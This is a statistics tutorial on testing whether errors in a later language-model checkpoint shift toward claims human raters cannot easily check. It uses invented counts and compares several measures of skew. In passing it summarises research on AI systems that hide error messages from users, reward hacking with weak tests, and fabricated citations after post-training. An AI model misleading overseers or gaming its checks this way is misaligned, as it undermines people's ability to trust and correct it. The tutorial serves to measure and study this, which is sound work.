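# Statistical tests for comparing error rates by verifiability across model checkpoints

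## What is compared, and what would a shift in errors look like?

Developers improve large language models partly by asking people to rate the models' replies and then adjusting the models towards the kind of reply that people rate highly. Raters catch some errors easily and miss others, so this training may reduce errors faster where raters can check the work than where they cannot. To find out whether that has happened, an analyst gives the same prompts to an earlier and a later version of one model, then counts errors separately in material that a rater could have verified and in material that a rater could not. Few researchers have made exactly this comparison, and most of the method comes from general statistics.

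### How a rating becomes a change in the model

The usual procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters read two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) gives the standard formula. For a prompt x with a chosen reply c and a rejected reply d, the fitting procedure minimises

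−log σ( r(x, c) − r(x, d) )

on average over all pairs. Here r is the reward model's score, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns a difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The quantity is small when the chosen reply outscores the rejected one by a wide margin. In the last step the language model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model's parameters so that high-scoring replies become more probable.

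The formula has no term for correctness, which counts only to the extent that it influenced a rater's choice. Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations*, showed volunteers short descriptions of images, some with one wrong word. One description called a visibly cloudy sky cloudless, and at least four in five volunteers caught the error. Another wrongly said a boat was made of wood, and one in five caught it. If these volunteers had been rating replies for training, the model would have lost reward for the sky error but mostly kept it for the boat error. Training would then have removed the first error and left the second about as likely as before.

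In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied theoretically what happens when raters see only part of what happened. In their example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the user by redirecting them. A user who takes a clean log as a good sign will prefer a failed installation with a hidden error message to one with a visible message. Under their assumptions, training favours whatever looks best to the human, given what the human believes about the unseen part, even with unlimited comparisons.

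An error that does not reduce reward need not become more common, though. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analysed the parallel case of an automatic checker that accepts every correct reply and some wrong ones. The probability p that the checker accepts a reply is the probability that the reply is correct plus the probability that it is wrong but accepted. Training raises p, but q, the share of accepted replies that are wrong, may rise, fall or stay the same, and the reward alone does not determine which. Correct replies become rarer while reward rises only if p times the rate at which q rises exceeds (1 − q) times the rate at which p rises, that is, if the rise in q removes more correct replies than the rise in p adds.

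As a model trained on human ratings gets better at its tasks, it will probably make fewer errors of every kind, including those that raters miss. Errors that raters catch should fall faster, because training also penalizes them directly. Automatic checks may widen the gap. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats them as a complement to human ratings, useful in mathematics and coding, where a program can often verify the answer. Training on both sources penalizes some checkable errors twice.

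Evidence suggests that raters' misses are not random. The argument depends on this, because random misses would average out over many comparisons. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers mark specific errors in 900 outputs and another group score the same outputs for overall quality. Refusals to answer lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. In a second experiment, crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers found by reading carefully, and the gap was larger when the text was assertive. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) similarly describes evaluators who skim and give fluent answers the benefit of the doubt.

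### Where the errors lie, and why

The tests measure where errors occur, not why they occur there. Errors can shift without a model intending to mislead anyone, and two recent experiments show how easily the same pattern of errors can have different causes.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small code models on short programming tasks and rewarded any program that passed the task's original tests, about three per task. Some programs passed these but failed a much larger set of extra tests. In the main model, such programs made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference well within chance. The untrained models had already produced the same kinds of wrong output. The algorithm scored each program against others written for the same task, and a wrong program that passed earned the same reward as a correct one.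 Zhang interprets the results as the weak tests failing to correct errors the model already made, with no sign that it learned to exploit the tests. If other errors disappear while these remain, the share of errors that the tests miss will rise even though the model has not learned to exploit them. The runs were short and the models small, so this may not hold at larger scale.

In the second experiment, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026, *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*) trained models to answer questions about images, using a reward based on agreement with a reference answer and not on ratings. They had already sorted the test questions by how easily people spot the error involved. In the smallest model, the error rate more than halved on questions with obvious errors, from 49.6% to 23.4%, but fell by less than a quarter on questions with elusive ones, from 72.1% to 55.5%. The other two models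 showed the same pattern. Raters' blind spots can't explain it, because the reward treated both kinds of question alike. The details that people overlook are probably hard for the models too. The predicted shift would therefore appear if ratings were to blame, but it might also appear if they were not.

### From outputs to a table of claims

A *checkpoint* is a version of a model saved at one point in its training. The tests compare an earlier checkpoint, A, with a later one, B. An *output* is a checkpoint's complete response to one prompt. A *claim* is the smallest unit of an output that someone marks right or wrong, such as a statement, a proof step or a code function.

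A claim is *checkable* if a rater with the usual time and tools could verify it, and *hard-to-check* otherwise. An analyst can draw the line by experiment. In the study with the wooden boat, Pang and colleagues gave five people 15 seconds to find the wrong word in each description. They called an error obvious if at least four people found it and elusive if at most two did. If three found it, they called it elusive when the median response took longer than 12 seconds and otherwise put it in neither class.

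That scheme sorts errors, but an error rate also needs a denominator, so the analyst has to classify the correct claims by the same rule. This should preferably happen before anyone knows which claims are wrong or which checkpoint wrote them. In practice, the analyst classifies each claim by its type, such as whether it is about the weather in a picture or the material of an object.

Each claim has a *reference label*, the best available judgement of whether the claim is wrong. The label may come from experts without time limits, from hidden tests or from a known answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after training, using answers agreed by untimed readers for one task and a full set of unit tests for the other. Training records cannot replace these labels. Moya and colleagues prove that, with a fixed checker,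 the complete log of prompts, replies and rewards has the same probability distribution whether or not some accepted replies are wrong. Somebody therefore has to audit the replies, and the auditors may also err more on those that are hard to check.

With labels in hand, the data form a table with one row per claim. The rows below are invented:

| Prompt | Checkpoint | Output | Class | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
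| 1 | A | 1-A | checkable | right |
| 1 | A | 1-A | checkable | wrong |
| 1 | A | 1-A | hard-to-check | wrong |
| 1 | B | 1-B | checkable | right |
| 1 | B | 1-B | hard-to-check | wrong |
| 2 | A | 2-A | hard-to-check | right |

Both checkpoints answer the same prompt, so the analyst can pair their outputs, but the claims inside those outputs may not pair up. If the prompt asks for a free-text account of a historical event, checkpoint A may give a date that B leaves out, and B may name a source that A never mentions. The third claim in one output then has no counterpart in the other. Fixed-slot tasks avoid this problem because every output has the same parts, such as the fields of a form, the prescribed steps of a proof, or the listed modules of a program. The analyst can then check whether A, B, or both were wrong at each location. Pang and colleagues used both kinds of data in their work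 on reference-answer rewards. Every model answered the same test questions. In a separate study, the untrained and trained versions of one model described the same images freely, and the researchers had to identify erroneous sentences in each version's own text.

In free text, the mix of claims can also differ between checkpoints. If B writes twice as many hard-to-check claims as A, it may make more errors on them without being less reliable. The basic quantity is therefore the *conditional error rate*, the proportion of one checkpoint's claims in one class that are wrong. Two checkpoints and two classes give four such rates.

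### An invented dataset

Suppose that an analyst has 400 prompts and collects one output per checkpoint for each. Every output contains five checkable and five hard-to-check claims. That makes 2,000 claims per class and checkpoint, and 8,000 rows in all. Real outputs would never be so regular, but the even numbers keep the arithmetic visible. These are the invented counts:

| Class | Checkpoint A: wrong of 2,000 | Checkpoint B: wrong of 2,000 |
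|---|---|---|
| Checkable | 200 (10%) | 80 (4%) |
| Hard-to-check | 400 (20%) | 320 (16%) |

Checkpoint B's checkable errors are down by 60% and its hard-to-check errors by 20%, which is the pattern the argument about ratings predicts.

### The hypotheses and the vocabulary of testing

The *null hypothesis* is that the error rate changed to the same extent in both classes from A to B, and that any difference between the changes in the sample is due to chance. The *alternative* is that the error rate fell less, or rose more, for hard-to-check claims than for checkable ones. To also detect a shift in the opposite direction, an analyst can use the two-sided alternative that the changes differ.

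The null hypothesis allows B to be much better than A. In the invented data, the checkable error rate fell to two fifths of its old value. If "the same extent" means the same proportion, then under the null hypothesis the hard-to-check rate would fall from 20% to 8%. That would leave 160 wrong claims, but the data contain 320. Measuring the fall on a different scale would give a different figure.

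The counts depend partly on chance, because another set of 400 prompts, or a second output for each prompt, would have given different ones. The *standard error* measures how much an estimate would typically vary over such repetitions. For an error rate e from n independent claims, it is √(e(1 − e)/n). For B's checkable rate in the invented data, that is √(0.04 × 0.96/2,000), or about 0.44 percentage points. The true standard error is probably larger, because claims in the same output tend to be wrong together and so are not independent.

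A *confidence interval* is a range around an estimate, calculated from its standard error. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from about 3.1% to 4.9%. Over many repetitions, about 95% of intervals built this way would contain the true value. In a real example from Zhang, models that trained on the stronger tests finished 0.20 percentage points ahead of those that trained on the weak ones, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74. Zero lies inside the interval, so the data do not establish a difference, but they make a gap of several points implausible.

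The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of a result at least as far from what that hypothesis predicts as the one observed. With a p-value of 0.03, about three studies in a hundred would show a difference at least this large if the null hypothesis were true. By convention, many researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. It also does not measure the size of the shift, because a very large sample can give a tiny p-value for a trivial difference.

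*Power* is the probability that a test will reject the null hypothesis when a shift of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 80% and choose their sample size accordingly. The brain-recording experiment in *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026) needed 19 participants for 80% power at the 5% level, according to a calculation from pilot data, and the researchers recruited 27. A test with too little power can easily miss a real shift. Zhang used five training runs on each side and notes that this design could not reliably detect true gaps between roughly 0.2 and 1.5 points.

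## Which number measures the shift?

The invented data contain four error rates: 10% and 4% for checkable claims at checkpoints A and B, and 20% and 16% for hard-to-check claims. To test for a shift, an analyst has to combine them into one number whose value under the null hypothesis is known. That number should measure *skew*, a change between checkpoints in how errors divide between the two classes, beyond any change in the *overall error rate* (the proportion of all of a checkpoint's claims that are wrong). Skew can be measured in at least four ways, and on the invented data only some of them give good evidence of it.

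### Four candidates

The *hard-to-check share* is the proportion of a checkpoint's errors that are in hard-to-check claims. Checkpoint A made 600 errors, 400 of them in hard-to-check claims, so its share is 66.7%. Checkpoint B made 400 errors, 320 of them in hard-to-check claims, so its share is 80%. Anyone with a set of confirmed errors can calculate this share without knowing how many claims were right.

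The *ratio of rate ratios* compares proportional changes. B's error rate in hard-to-check claims is 16/20 = 0.8 times A's, and in checkable claims it is 4/10 = 0.4 times A's. Dividing 0.8 by 0.4 gives 2.0. A value of 1 would mean that both rates changed by the same factor.

The *ratio of odds ratios* makes the same comparison with odds, the number of wrong claims divided by the number of right ones, or e/(1 − e) for an error rate e. For hard-to-check claims the odds go from 0.250 to 0.190, a ratio of 0.762. For checkable claims they go from 0.111 to 0.042, a ratio of 0.375. The ratio of odds ratios is therefore 0.762/0.375, or 2.03. This measure is common because logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, estimates it.

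The *difference in differences* is the change in the hard-to-check rate minus the change in the checkable rate, which is −4 − (−6) = +2 percentage points. Epidemiologists call this quantity the interaction contrast. *Interaction and Effect Modification in Clinical and Epidemiological Studies* (Kowall, Stang and Rathmann, 2025) defines it as the risk with two factors present, minus the risk with each factor alone, plus the risk with neither. Here the factors are "checkpoint B" and "hard-to-check", so the contrast is 16 − 20 − 4 + 10 = 2 points.

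The two ratio measures are close here because most claims are right. In general,

ratio of odds ratios = ratio of rate ratios × (a₂ × b₁)/(b₂ × a₁)

where a₁ and a₂ are the proportions of A's checkable and hard-to-check claims that are right, and b₁ and b₂ are the same proportions for B. In the invented data the correction is (0.80 × 0.96)/(0.84 × 0.90) = 1.016. It can be much larger when errors are common. Campbell, Gatto and Schwartz, in *Distributional interaction*, give a hypothetical study in which low aspirin intake triples the risk of polyps in people with a high-risk gene variant (25% to 75%) and in people without it (10% to 30%). The ratio of rate ratios is therefore 1. The odds ratios are 9.0 and 3.9, and dividing one by the other gives 2.3, an apparent interaction that comes entirely from the use of odds. In their calculations the two measures begin to diverge noticeably once the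 baseline risk reaches about 3% to 5%. Models often make far more errors than that on difficult tasks, so a logistic model's output should not be read as a ratio of rates without a check.

One advantage of odds is that counting right claims instead of wrong ones only inverts the ratio of odds ratios, from 2.03 to 1/2.03. The ratio of rates lacks this symmetry. In the invented data, accuracy rose from 80% to 84% on hard-to-check claims, a factor of 1.05, and from 90% to 96% on checkable claims, a factor of 1.07. The ratio of these factors is 0.98, which looks like almost no skew. An analyst who works with ratios of rates should therefore calculate them from error rates, not from the accuracy scores that benchmarks usually report.

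### Error counts and the mix of claims

The share and the ratio of rate ratios look unrelated, since one uses only errors and the other uses error rates. An identity connects them. Suppose that checkpoint A gets w₁ of its n₁ checkable claims and w₂ of its n₂ hard-to-check claims wrong, and that B gets w₃ of n₃ and w₄ of n₄ wrong in the same order. Then

ratio of rate ratios = [(w₄/n₄)/(w₂/n₂)] / [(w₃/n₃)/(w₁/n₁)]

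and collecting the errors and the claims separately gives

ratio of rate ratios = (w₁ × w₄)/(w₂ × w₃) × (n₂ × n₃)/(n₁ × n₄).

The part with the w's is the odds ratio in the two-by-two table of error counts. The odds that an error is in a hard-to-check claim are 400 to 200, or 2, for A and 320 to 80, or 4, for B, so the odds ratio is 2.0. This equals the ratio of rate ratios because every n in the invented data is 2,000, which makes the part with the n's equal to 1. In this case, the rise in the share from 66.7% to 80% and the ratio of 2.0 describe the same change.

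Moon and Kim (2022), in *Case-only approach applied in environmental epidemiology*, set out this identity for medical studies that examine only people who have a disease. They point out that it does not depend on the disease being rare. The four groups can also differ in size. For checkpoints, the identity requires A and B to divide their claims between the two classes in the same proportion, but B may write twice as many claims as A.

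If the mix of claims changes, the share of errors that are hard to check can mislead in either direction. In one variant of the invented data, B has the same error rates as A, 10% and 20%, but writes 4,000 hard-to-check claims instead of 2,000. It makes 200 checkable errors and 800 hard-to-check ones, so its share is 80%, as in the original data, even though it is no more or less reliable than A on either class of claim. In a second variant, B has its original rates of 4% and 16% but writes only 1,000 hard-to-check claims. It makes 80 checkable errors and 160 hard-to-check ones, for a share of 66.7%. That equals A's share, so the comparison does not show that B improved more on checkable claims. *Causal Inference with Case-Only Studies in Injury Epidemiology Research* treats the medical equivalent, an odds ratio calculated from cases alone, as uninterpretable when the two factors are associated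 in the underlying population.

Training can greatly change what a model writes. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put the same 900 questions, under four prompts, to checkpoints from successive stages of training. Over post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, the average number of citations per output rose from 0.26 to 1.41 in one model family and from 0.09 to 1.31 in another. Citations are often hard to check because the rater has to look them up. Even if the fabrication rate per citation had stayed constant, the later checkpoints would have produced many times more fabricated citations.

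The remedy is to model errors per claim. In a Poisson regression, the usual model for counts, the analyst can write

log(expected errors) = log(claims) + β₀ + β₁·B + β₂·H + β₃·(B × H)

where B is 1 for checkpoint B and 0 for A, and H is 1 for hard-to-check claims and 0 for checkable ones. The term log(claims) is an *offset*, a predictor whose coefficient the analyst fixes at 1 instead of estimating it. *Fitting additive Poisson models* explains the device for disease counts: moving the offset to the left-hand side turns the logarithm of a count into the logarithm of a rate. In the invented data e^β₀ is 0.10, e^β₁ is 0.4 and e^β₂ is 2. The last coefficient gives e^β₃ = 2.0, the ratio of rate ratios, and multiplying all four numbers returns B's hard-to-check rate of 0.16. If the analyst leaves the offset out, e^β₃ becomes the odds ratio of the raw counts. For the variant in which B only writes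 more hard-to-check claims, the model then gives 2.0 without the offset and 1.0 with it.

Some analysts prefer to estimate the coefficient on the denominator, since events may not grow in exact proportion to the number of units at risk. In a dispute over badger culling and cattle tuberculosis, *Randomised Badger Culling Trial*, a comment on an earlier analysis, objects to a model that estimated this coefficient at 0.04. Taken literally, that estimate means the number of infected herds hardly depended on the number of herds, which the comment calls biologically implausible. With a coefficient near zero, a model for claims would compare raw error counts again, so the change in mix would again affect the comparison.

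An offset corrects for the number of claims but not for their difficulty. If B's extra hard-to-check claims are about more obscure topics than A's, B's error rate in that class may rise even though B is just as reliable as A on the claims both would make. Fixed-slot tasks avoid this problem. In free text, the analyst can at least compare error rates within narrower types of claim, such as dates or citations.

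### The same data on two scales

For the ratio of rate ratios, the standard error comes from the four error counts. When errors are rare, a count w varies over repetitions with a standard deviation of about √w, which is 1/√w as a proportion of the count. A small proportional change in a number is roughly the change in its logarithm, so the variance of log w is about 1/w. *Estimating transmission parameters from stochastic epidemic models using survival analysis techniques* uses this rule for infection rates: with 974 infections, the variance of the log rate is 1/974. The log of the ratio of rate ratios adds and subtracts four such logarithms. If the counts are independent, their variances add:

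√(1/200 + 1/400 + 1/80 + 1/320) = 0.152

B's 80 checkable errors supply more than half of the variance. The logarithm of 2.0 is 0.693, and dividing it by the standard error of 0.152 gives a *z* statistic of 4.6. The *z* statistic is the distance of an estimate from its null value in standard errors, and values beyond 1.96 in either direction correspond to p-values below 0.05. The 95% interval runs from 0.395 to 0.991 on the log scale, or from about 1.5 to 2.7 as a ratio. When errors are not rare, the analyst replaces each 1/w with 1/w − 1/n, which here lowers the standard error to 0.145. For the ratio of odds ratios, each term is 1/w plus 1 divided by the number of right claims, which gives a standard error of 0.159.

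*Interaction revisited* (Altman and Bland, 2003) describes the same test for two published relative risks, which is useful when a paper reports rate ratios but no raw counts. In the trials it uses as an example, hormone therapy cut fractures by 33% in younger women (p = 0.03) and by 12% in older women (p = 0.22). The ratio of the two relative risks is 0.76, with a 95% interval from 0.49 to 1.17, so the trials give no good evidence that the effect differs between the age groups, even though only one result was significant. Similarly, a significant fall in checkable errors without a significant fall in hard-to-check errors does not show that the two changes differ, because neither result tests the difference between them.

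The standard error of the difference in differences is the square root of the sum of the four rates' squared standard errors. This extends the formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) for the difference between two models' scores. Each rate e contributes e(1 − e)/2,000 to the sum, and the resulting standard error is 1.45 percentage points. The estimate is 2 points, so z is 1.4 and the p-value is about 0.17. The 95% interval, −0.8 to +4.8 points, includes zero.

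| Measure, on the invented data | Estimate | Value if no skew | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hard-to-check share | +13.3 points | 0, if the mix of claims is constant | 2.8 points | 4.8 |
| Ratio of rate ratios | 2.0 | 1 | 0.152 (log scale) | 4.6 |
| Ratio of odds ratios | 2.03 | 1 | 0.159 (log scale) | 4.4 |
| Difference in differences | +2 points | 0 | 1.45 points | 1.4 |

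All these standard errors treat the 8,000 claims as independent and are therefore probably too small.

The same 8,000 claims therefore give clear evidence of skew on the ratio scale and inconclusive evidence on the difference scale. These results are consistent because the two tests have different null hypotheses. An equal proportional fall would have put B's hard-to-check rate at 8%, as calculated earlier, while an equal fall in percentage points would have put it at 14%. The observed 16% is much closer to 14% than to 8%.

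Medical trials have produced the reverse pattern. White and Elbourne, in *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data*, analysed a British trial of ultrasound scans for infants with suspected hip problems. Among infants whose doctors strongly suspected a problem, scans reduced the proportion treated from 97% to 68%. Where suspicion was moderate, the proportion fell from 32% to 28%. The scans' effect did not differ significantly between the two groups when measured by risk ratios (p = 0.14), but it did when measured by odds ratios or by differences (both p < 0.001). An analyst who chose the scale after seeing the results could have reported either conclusion.

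### Matching the number to the question

The share of errors that are hard to check is the right number for a user who finds an error in B's output and wants to know whether a quick check would have caught it. The share should reflect the mix of claims for this purpose, and four out of five of B's errors lie where such a check would probably fail. But the share doesn't measure how often the user will encounter an error. B made 320 hard-to-check errors in 400 outputs, or 0.8 per output, compared with 1.0 for A. The share rose because checkable errors fell faster, from 0.5 to 0.2 per output. In general, it rises whenever hard-to-check errors fall by a smaller proportion than all errors, here 20% against 33%. Reporting only the share could therefore make an improved model sound more dangerous than its predecessor. The reverse can also happen, which is why Moya and colleagues aim their correction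 method at the probability of wrong but accepted replies, not at their share of all accepted replies.

Someone studying what training did to the model needs error rates per claim, and usually the ratio of rate ratios, which separates the reliability of B's claims from B's choice of what to write about. That separation is not always desirable. Naboulsi tested whether a request for citations raised fabrication more in post-trained checkpoints than in untrained ones, counting an output as fabricated if it contained at least one fabricated citation. Across fifteen checkpoints, the ratio of odds ratios was 6.75, and it dropped to 2.28 after adjusting for the number of citations. Part of the effect thus came from post-trained models citing more when asked. That part distorts a measure of reliability per citation, but a lawyer who receives the outputs still has to deal with the resulting fabrications.

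Differences are better suited to questions of harm. B made 320 hard-to-check errors in 2,000 claims, 40 more than it would have made if the hard-to-check rate had fallen by as many points as the checkable rate. Kowall and colleagues give the example of a scarce drug that raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in one genetic group and from 4% to 10% in another. The cure rate rises by a factor of 2.5 in both groups, but treating 100 people produces three extra cures in the first group and six in the second. A health service should therefore give the drug to the second group, and an organisation with few expert reviewers could use the same reasoning to decide which claims they should read.

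Ratios can also become enormous when a rate is close to zero. In Naboulsi's first analysis, with twelve checkpoints, the effect of asking for citations had a ratio of odds ratios of 101.6. Adding three more checkpoints lowered it to 6.75, while the same effect in percentage points changed much less, from 47.8 to 41.5. The ratio fell mainly because untrained checkpoints, when asked for citations, had an estimated fabrication rate of 0.77% in the smaller set and 10.08% in the larger one, where a newly added model fabricated often. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends giving absolute rates alongside any multiplier in such comparisons. In one of its examples, two related models exploited loopholes in 0.6% and 13.9% of cases, which is a 23-fold increase or a rise of 13.3 points. Kowall and colleagues note that reporting guidelines for medical trials also ask for both absolute and relative effects.

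Someone who reports several measures must still choose which one to test. White and Elbourne advise choosing, before the analysis, the scale on which the effect is most likely to be equal across groups. That requires some view of why the groups differ. In their example, 20% of people are unvaccinated in one district and 80% in another, and a vaccination campaign halves the figure in the first. If the second district's figure is high only because it never had a campaign, it should also halve, to 40%. If its residents distrust vaccines, a smaller fall is more plausible, perhaps to the 64% that an equal odds ratio implies.

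For checkpoints, a reasonable default is to assume that both error rates change by the same factor, as they would if a general improvement removed the same fraction of errors everywhere. If the argument about ratings is right, the factors should differ. A ratio above 1 would not by itself show that the ratings were responsible, because hard-to-check claims may also be harder for the model. It is probably best to specify the ratio of rate ratios as the main measure in advance, include the offset, and publish all four error rates so that readers can calculate the other measures.

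### When verifiability is a matter of degree

Two classes are a simplification. The wooden-boat study, for example, reduced a count of successful volunteers, from zero to five, to "obvious" or "elusive". An analyst can keep the finer information by giving each claim a score s, the proportion of a test panel that fails to verify claims of that type in the usual time. A score of 0 means that everyone succeeds and a score of 1 that nobody does. The logistic model is then

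log-odds(wrong) = α + β·B + γ·s + δ·(B × s)

The slope γ describes how steeply A's errors increase as claims become harder to check, and B's slope is γ + δ. If δ is zero, the two lines are parallel and there is no skew on the odds scale. A positive δ means B's errors are more concentrated than A's among claims that are hard to check.

If every claim scores either 0 or 1, this is the same as the two-class comparison. Scoring the invented classes as 0 and 1 gives a slope of 0.81 for A and 1.52 for B. The difference δ is 0.71, and e^0.71 is 2.03, the same ratio of odds ratios as before. The lines also give error rates for scores between 0 and 1, such as 14.3% at A and 8.2% at B for a claim that half the panel can verify.

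Splitting the score into two classes discards information. With a cut at one half, a claim that three of five people can verify counts the same as one that all five can, while a claim that two can verify falls into the other class. The test loses power, and the result may depend on where the cut is. A slope uses each claim's full score and needs no cut, but it assumes that the log-odds of an error change linearly with the score. Plotting the error rate in several bands of the score, separately for each checkpoint, will usually reveal a serious departure from this assumption. A score from a panel of five is also noisy, which tends to flatten both slopes and shrink the difference between them, so a larger panel is worthwhile if the expected shift is small.

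The shortcut of using errors alone carries over to scores as well. Moon and Kim describe a logistic regression among cases only, with one of the two factors left continuous. Applied to checkpoints, it predicts from s whether an error came from B or from A:

log-odds(error came from B) = γ₀ + γ₁·s

If A and B write claims with the same distribution of scores, e^γ₁ estimates the ratio of rate ratios between the two ends of the scale. The analyst can test whether the distributions match by fitting the same line to all claims, right and wrong. A slope near zero supports a match. Any other slope measures how far the mix of claims has moved, and the analyst can subtract that slope from γ₁.

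## How does a change in the overall error rate distort the estimate?

If a model improves on both classes of claims, at least one of the measures will usually show skew, even when training helped both equally, because a fall that is equal on one scale is generally unequal on the others. Much of this problem is not visible in the invented dataset because its error rates are low, so a second hypothetical example uses higher ones.

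### One improvement, three verdicts

Suppose checkpoint A gets 10% of checkable claims and 60% of hard-to-check claims wrong, and training then lowers the log-odds of an error by 1 in both classes. This multiplies the odds by e^(−1), or 0.368, so the odds fall from 0.111 to 0.041 for checkable claims and from 1.5 to 0.552 for hard-to-check claims. The error rates become 3.9% and 35.6%.

The odds fell by the same factor in both classes, so the ratio of odds ratios is 1, which means no skew. The hard-to-check rate is 0.593 times its old value and the checkable rate 0.393 times, so the ratio of rate ratios is 1.51, which means skew towards hard-to-check claims. In percentage points, the hard-to-check rate fell by 24.4 and the checkable rate by 6.1. The gap between them narrowed by 18.4 points, which means skew away from hard-to-check claims. A larger improvement pushes the last two measures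 further apart:

| Fall in log-odds, both classes | Checkable error rate | Hard-to-check error rate | Ratio of odds ratios | Ratio of rate ratios | Difference in differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 60% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 6.3% | 47.6% | 1 | 1.26 | −8.7 points |
| 1 | 3.9% | 35.6% | 1 | 1.51 | −18.4 points |
| 2 | 1.5% | 16.9% | 1 | 1.90 | −34.6 points |
| 3 | 0.6% | 6.9% | 1 | 2.11 | −43.6 points |

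More data would not resolve the disagreement between the two measures. With 2,000 independent claims per class and checkpoint, the ratio of 1.51 would be 3.1 standard errors above its null value on the log scale, and the difference in differences would be 10.6 standard errors below zero. Both results would be highly significant but in opposite directions, and a larger sample would make both more significant.

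The reason for the distortion is visible in a formula. If training multiplies the odds of an error by k, a class with error rate e ends up with a rate that is

k / (1 − e(1 − k))

times the old one. When errors are rare this factor is close to k, and as e approaches 1 it approaches 1. The class with more errors therefore always shows the smaller proportional fall. Hard-to-check claims usually have more errors, so on the ratio scale a uniform improvement in log-odds looks just like the shift that the argument about ratings predicts.

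If the checkable error rate starts at a and the hard-to-check rate at b, a uniform fall in log-odds cannot raise the ratio of rate ratios above (1 − a)/(1 − b), however large the fall. In the example, the limit is 0.9/0.4 = 2.25. The invented dataset starts at 10% and 20%, so its limit is 0.9/0.8, or about 1.13. Its ratio of 2.0 is too large for a uniform fall in log-odds to explain, since even the lower end of the interval, 1.5, is above that limit.

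Log-odds are not neutral either. If training had instead removed 60% of the errors in each class, the rates would have fallen from 10% to 4% and from 60% to 24%. The ratio of rate ratios would be 1, but the ratio of odds ratios would be 0.56, so an analyst using a logistic model would report that errors had shifted away from hard-to-check claims.

### Why the scale can create or remove skew

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, described the general problem in memory research, where experimenters measure how often people answer correctly but want to know about the quality of the information in memory. In his hypothetical experiment, the proportion of correct answers falls over time in two conditions, and it falls further in one of them. Whether people forget faster in that condition depends on the curve linking the quality of the information to the probability of a correct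 answer. Loftus drew four possible curves, all compatible with the same data. Under two of them, people forgot faster in that condition, under another they forgot equally fast in both, and under the last they forgot more slowly in that condition.

The only property the curves shared was that they were *monotone*, meaning that better information always gave more correct answers. If nothing else is known about the relation between information and correct answers, a change of scale can remove any interaction in which the lines on a graph do not cross, and it can also create an interaction where there was none. An S-shaped curve, such as the logistic curve behind log-odds, does not solve this problem, because it bends one way at low values and the other way at high values.

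For checkpoints, the unobserved quantity is something like ability, and the error rate is a nonlinear measure of it. Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, note that two purely additive effects can produce an apparent interaction when the measure is nonlinear. In the example above, the additive effects are that hard-to-check claims are more difficult and that B is better than A.

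In real data, too, the sign of an interaction can depend on the scale. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) gives figures for lung cancer. The risk was 0.11% for people who neither smoked nor had been exposed to asbestos, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.50% with both. The combined risk is 2.99 percentage points higher than it would be if the separate effects added, but only 0.78 times what it would be if they multiplied. If both factors affect the outcome, a lack of interaction on the ratio scale implies an interaction on the difference scale, and vice versa. So whenever B's error rates differ from A's and the two classes differ from each other, there is skew on at least one of these scales, and we learn nothing new by finding skew on some scale.

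Researchers often overlook that a change of scale can remove some interactions. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, reviewed the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging* and found 66 significant interactions between two factors with two levels each. They classified only four as impossible to remove by a change of scale. When they showed hypothetical results to 100 psychology students and staff, only four people correctly identified a removable interaction as removable.

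Measuring a loss of accuracy in points or as a proportion can also change which language model appears more robust. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) measures how much accuracy models lose when test questions are reworded without changing their meaning. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, larger models lost more accuracy (a correlation of 0.84), and the paper takes this to suggest that they are less robust on that test. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) splits the text into unusual fragments and measures the loss as a proportion of the original accuracy. This loss shrank from 14.65% to 10.84% as models grew, and the paper calls the larger models more robust. The two papers do not contradict each other, because they changed the text in different ways. But if a small model had originally scored 50% and a large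 one 80%, those proportional losses would be 7.3 and 8.7 points, and the larger model would be less robust when measured in points.

### What survives a change of scale

If the hard-to-check error rate rises from A to B while the checkable rate falls, skew appears on every scale, because a monotone change of scale cannot turn a rise into a fall. VanderWeele and Knol describe a breast cancer trial with this pattern. Patients under 50 with low levels of a hormone receptor were more likely to remain free of disease for three years without the drug tamoxifen, while patients in all other groups were more likely to do so with it.

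Skew also remains if both error rates fall and the class that had the higher rate ends up with the lower one. Suppose the checkable rate falls from 30% to 10% and the hard-to-check rate falls from 25% to 15%. The fall from 30% to 10% includes the entire fall from 25% to 15%, so it is larger on any scale that applies to both classes.

Neither pattern is present in the invented dataset. The hard-to-check rate fell by 4 points, or 3.3 standard errors, and it was higher than the checkable rate at both checkpoints. A change of scale could therefore remove the skew. Squaring the error rates (in percent) would even reverse it, because the squares fall by 144 for hard-to-check claims and by 84 for checkable ones. It is hard to think of a model of training under which squared error rates would fall in parallel, but more data cannot rule out such a scale. Ruling it out requires an argument about how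 training works.

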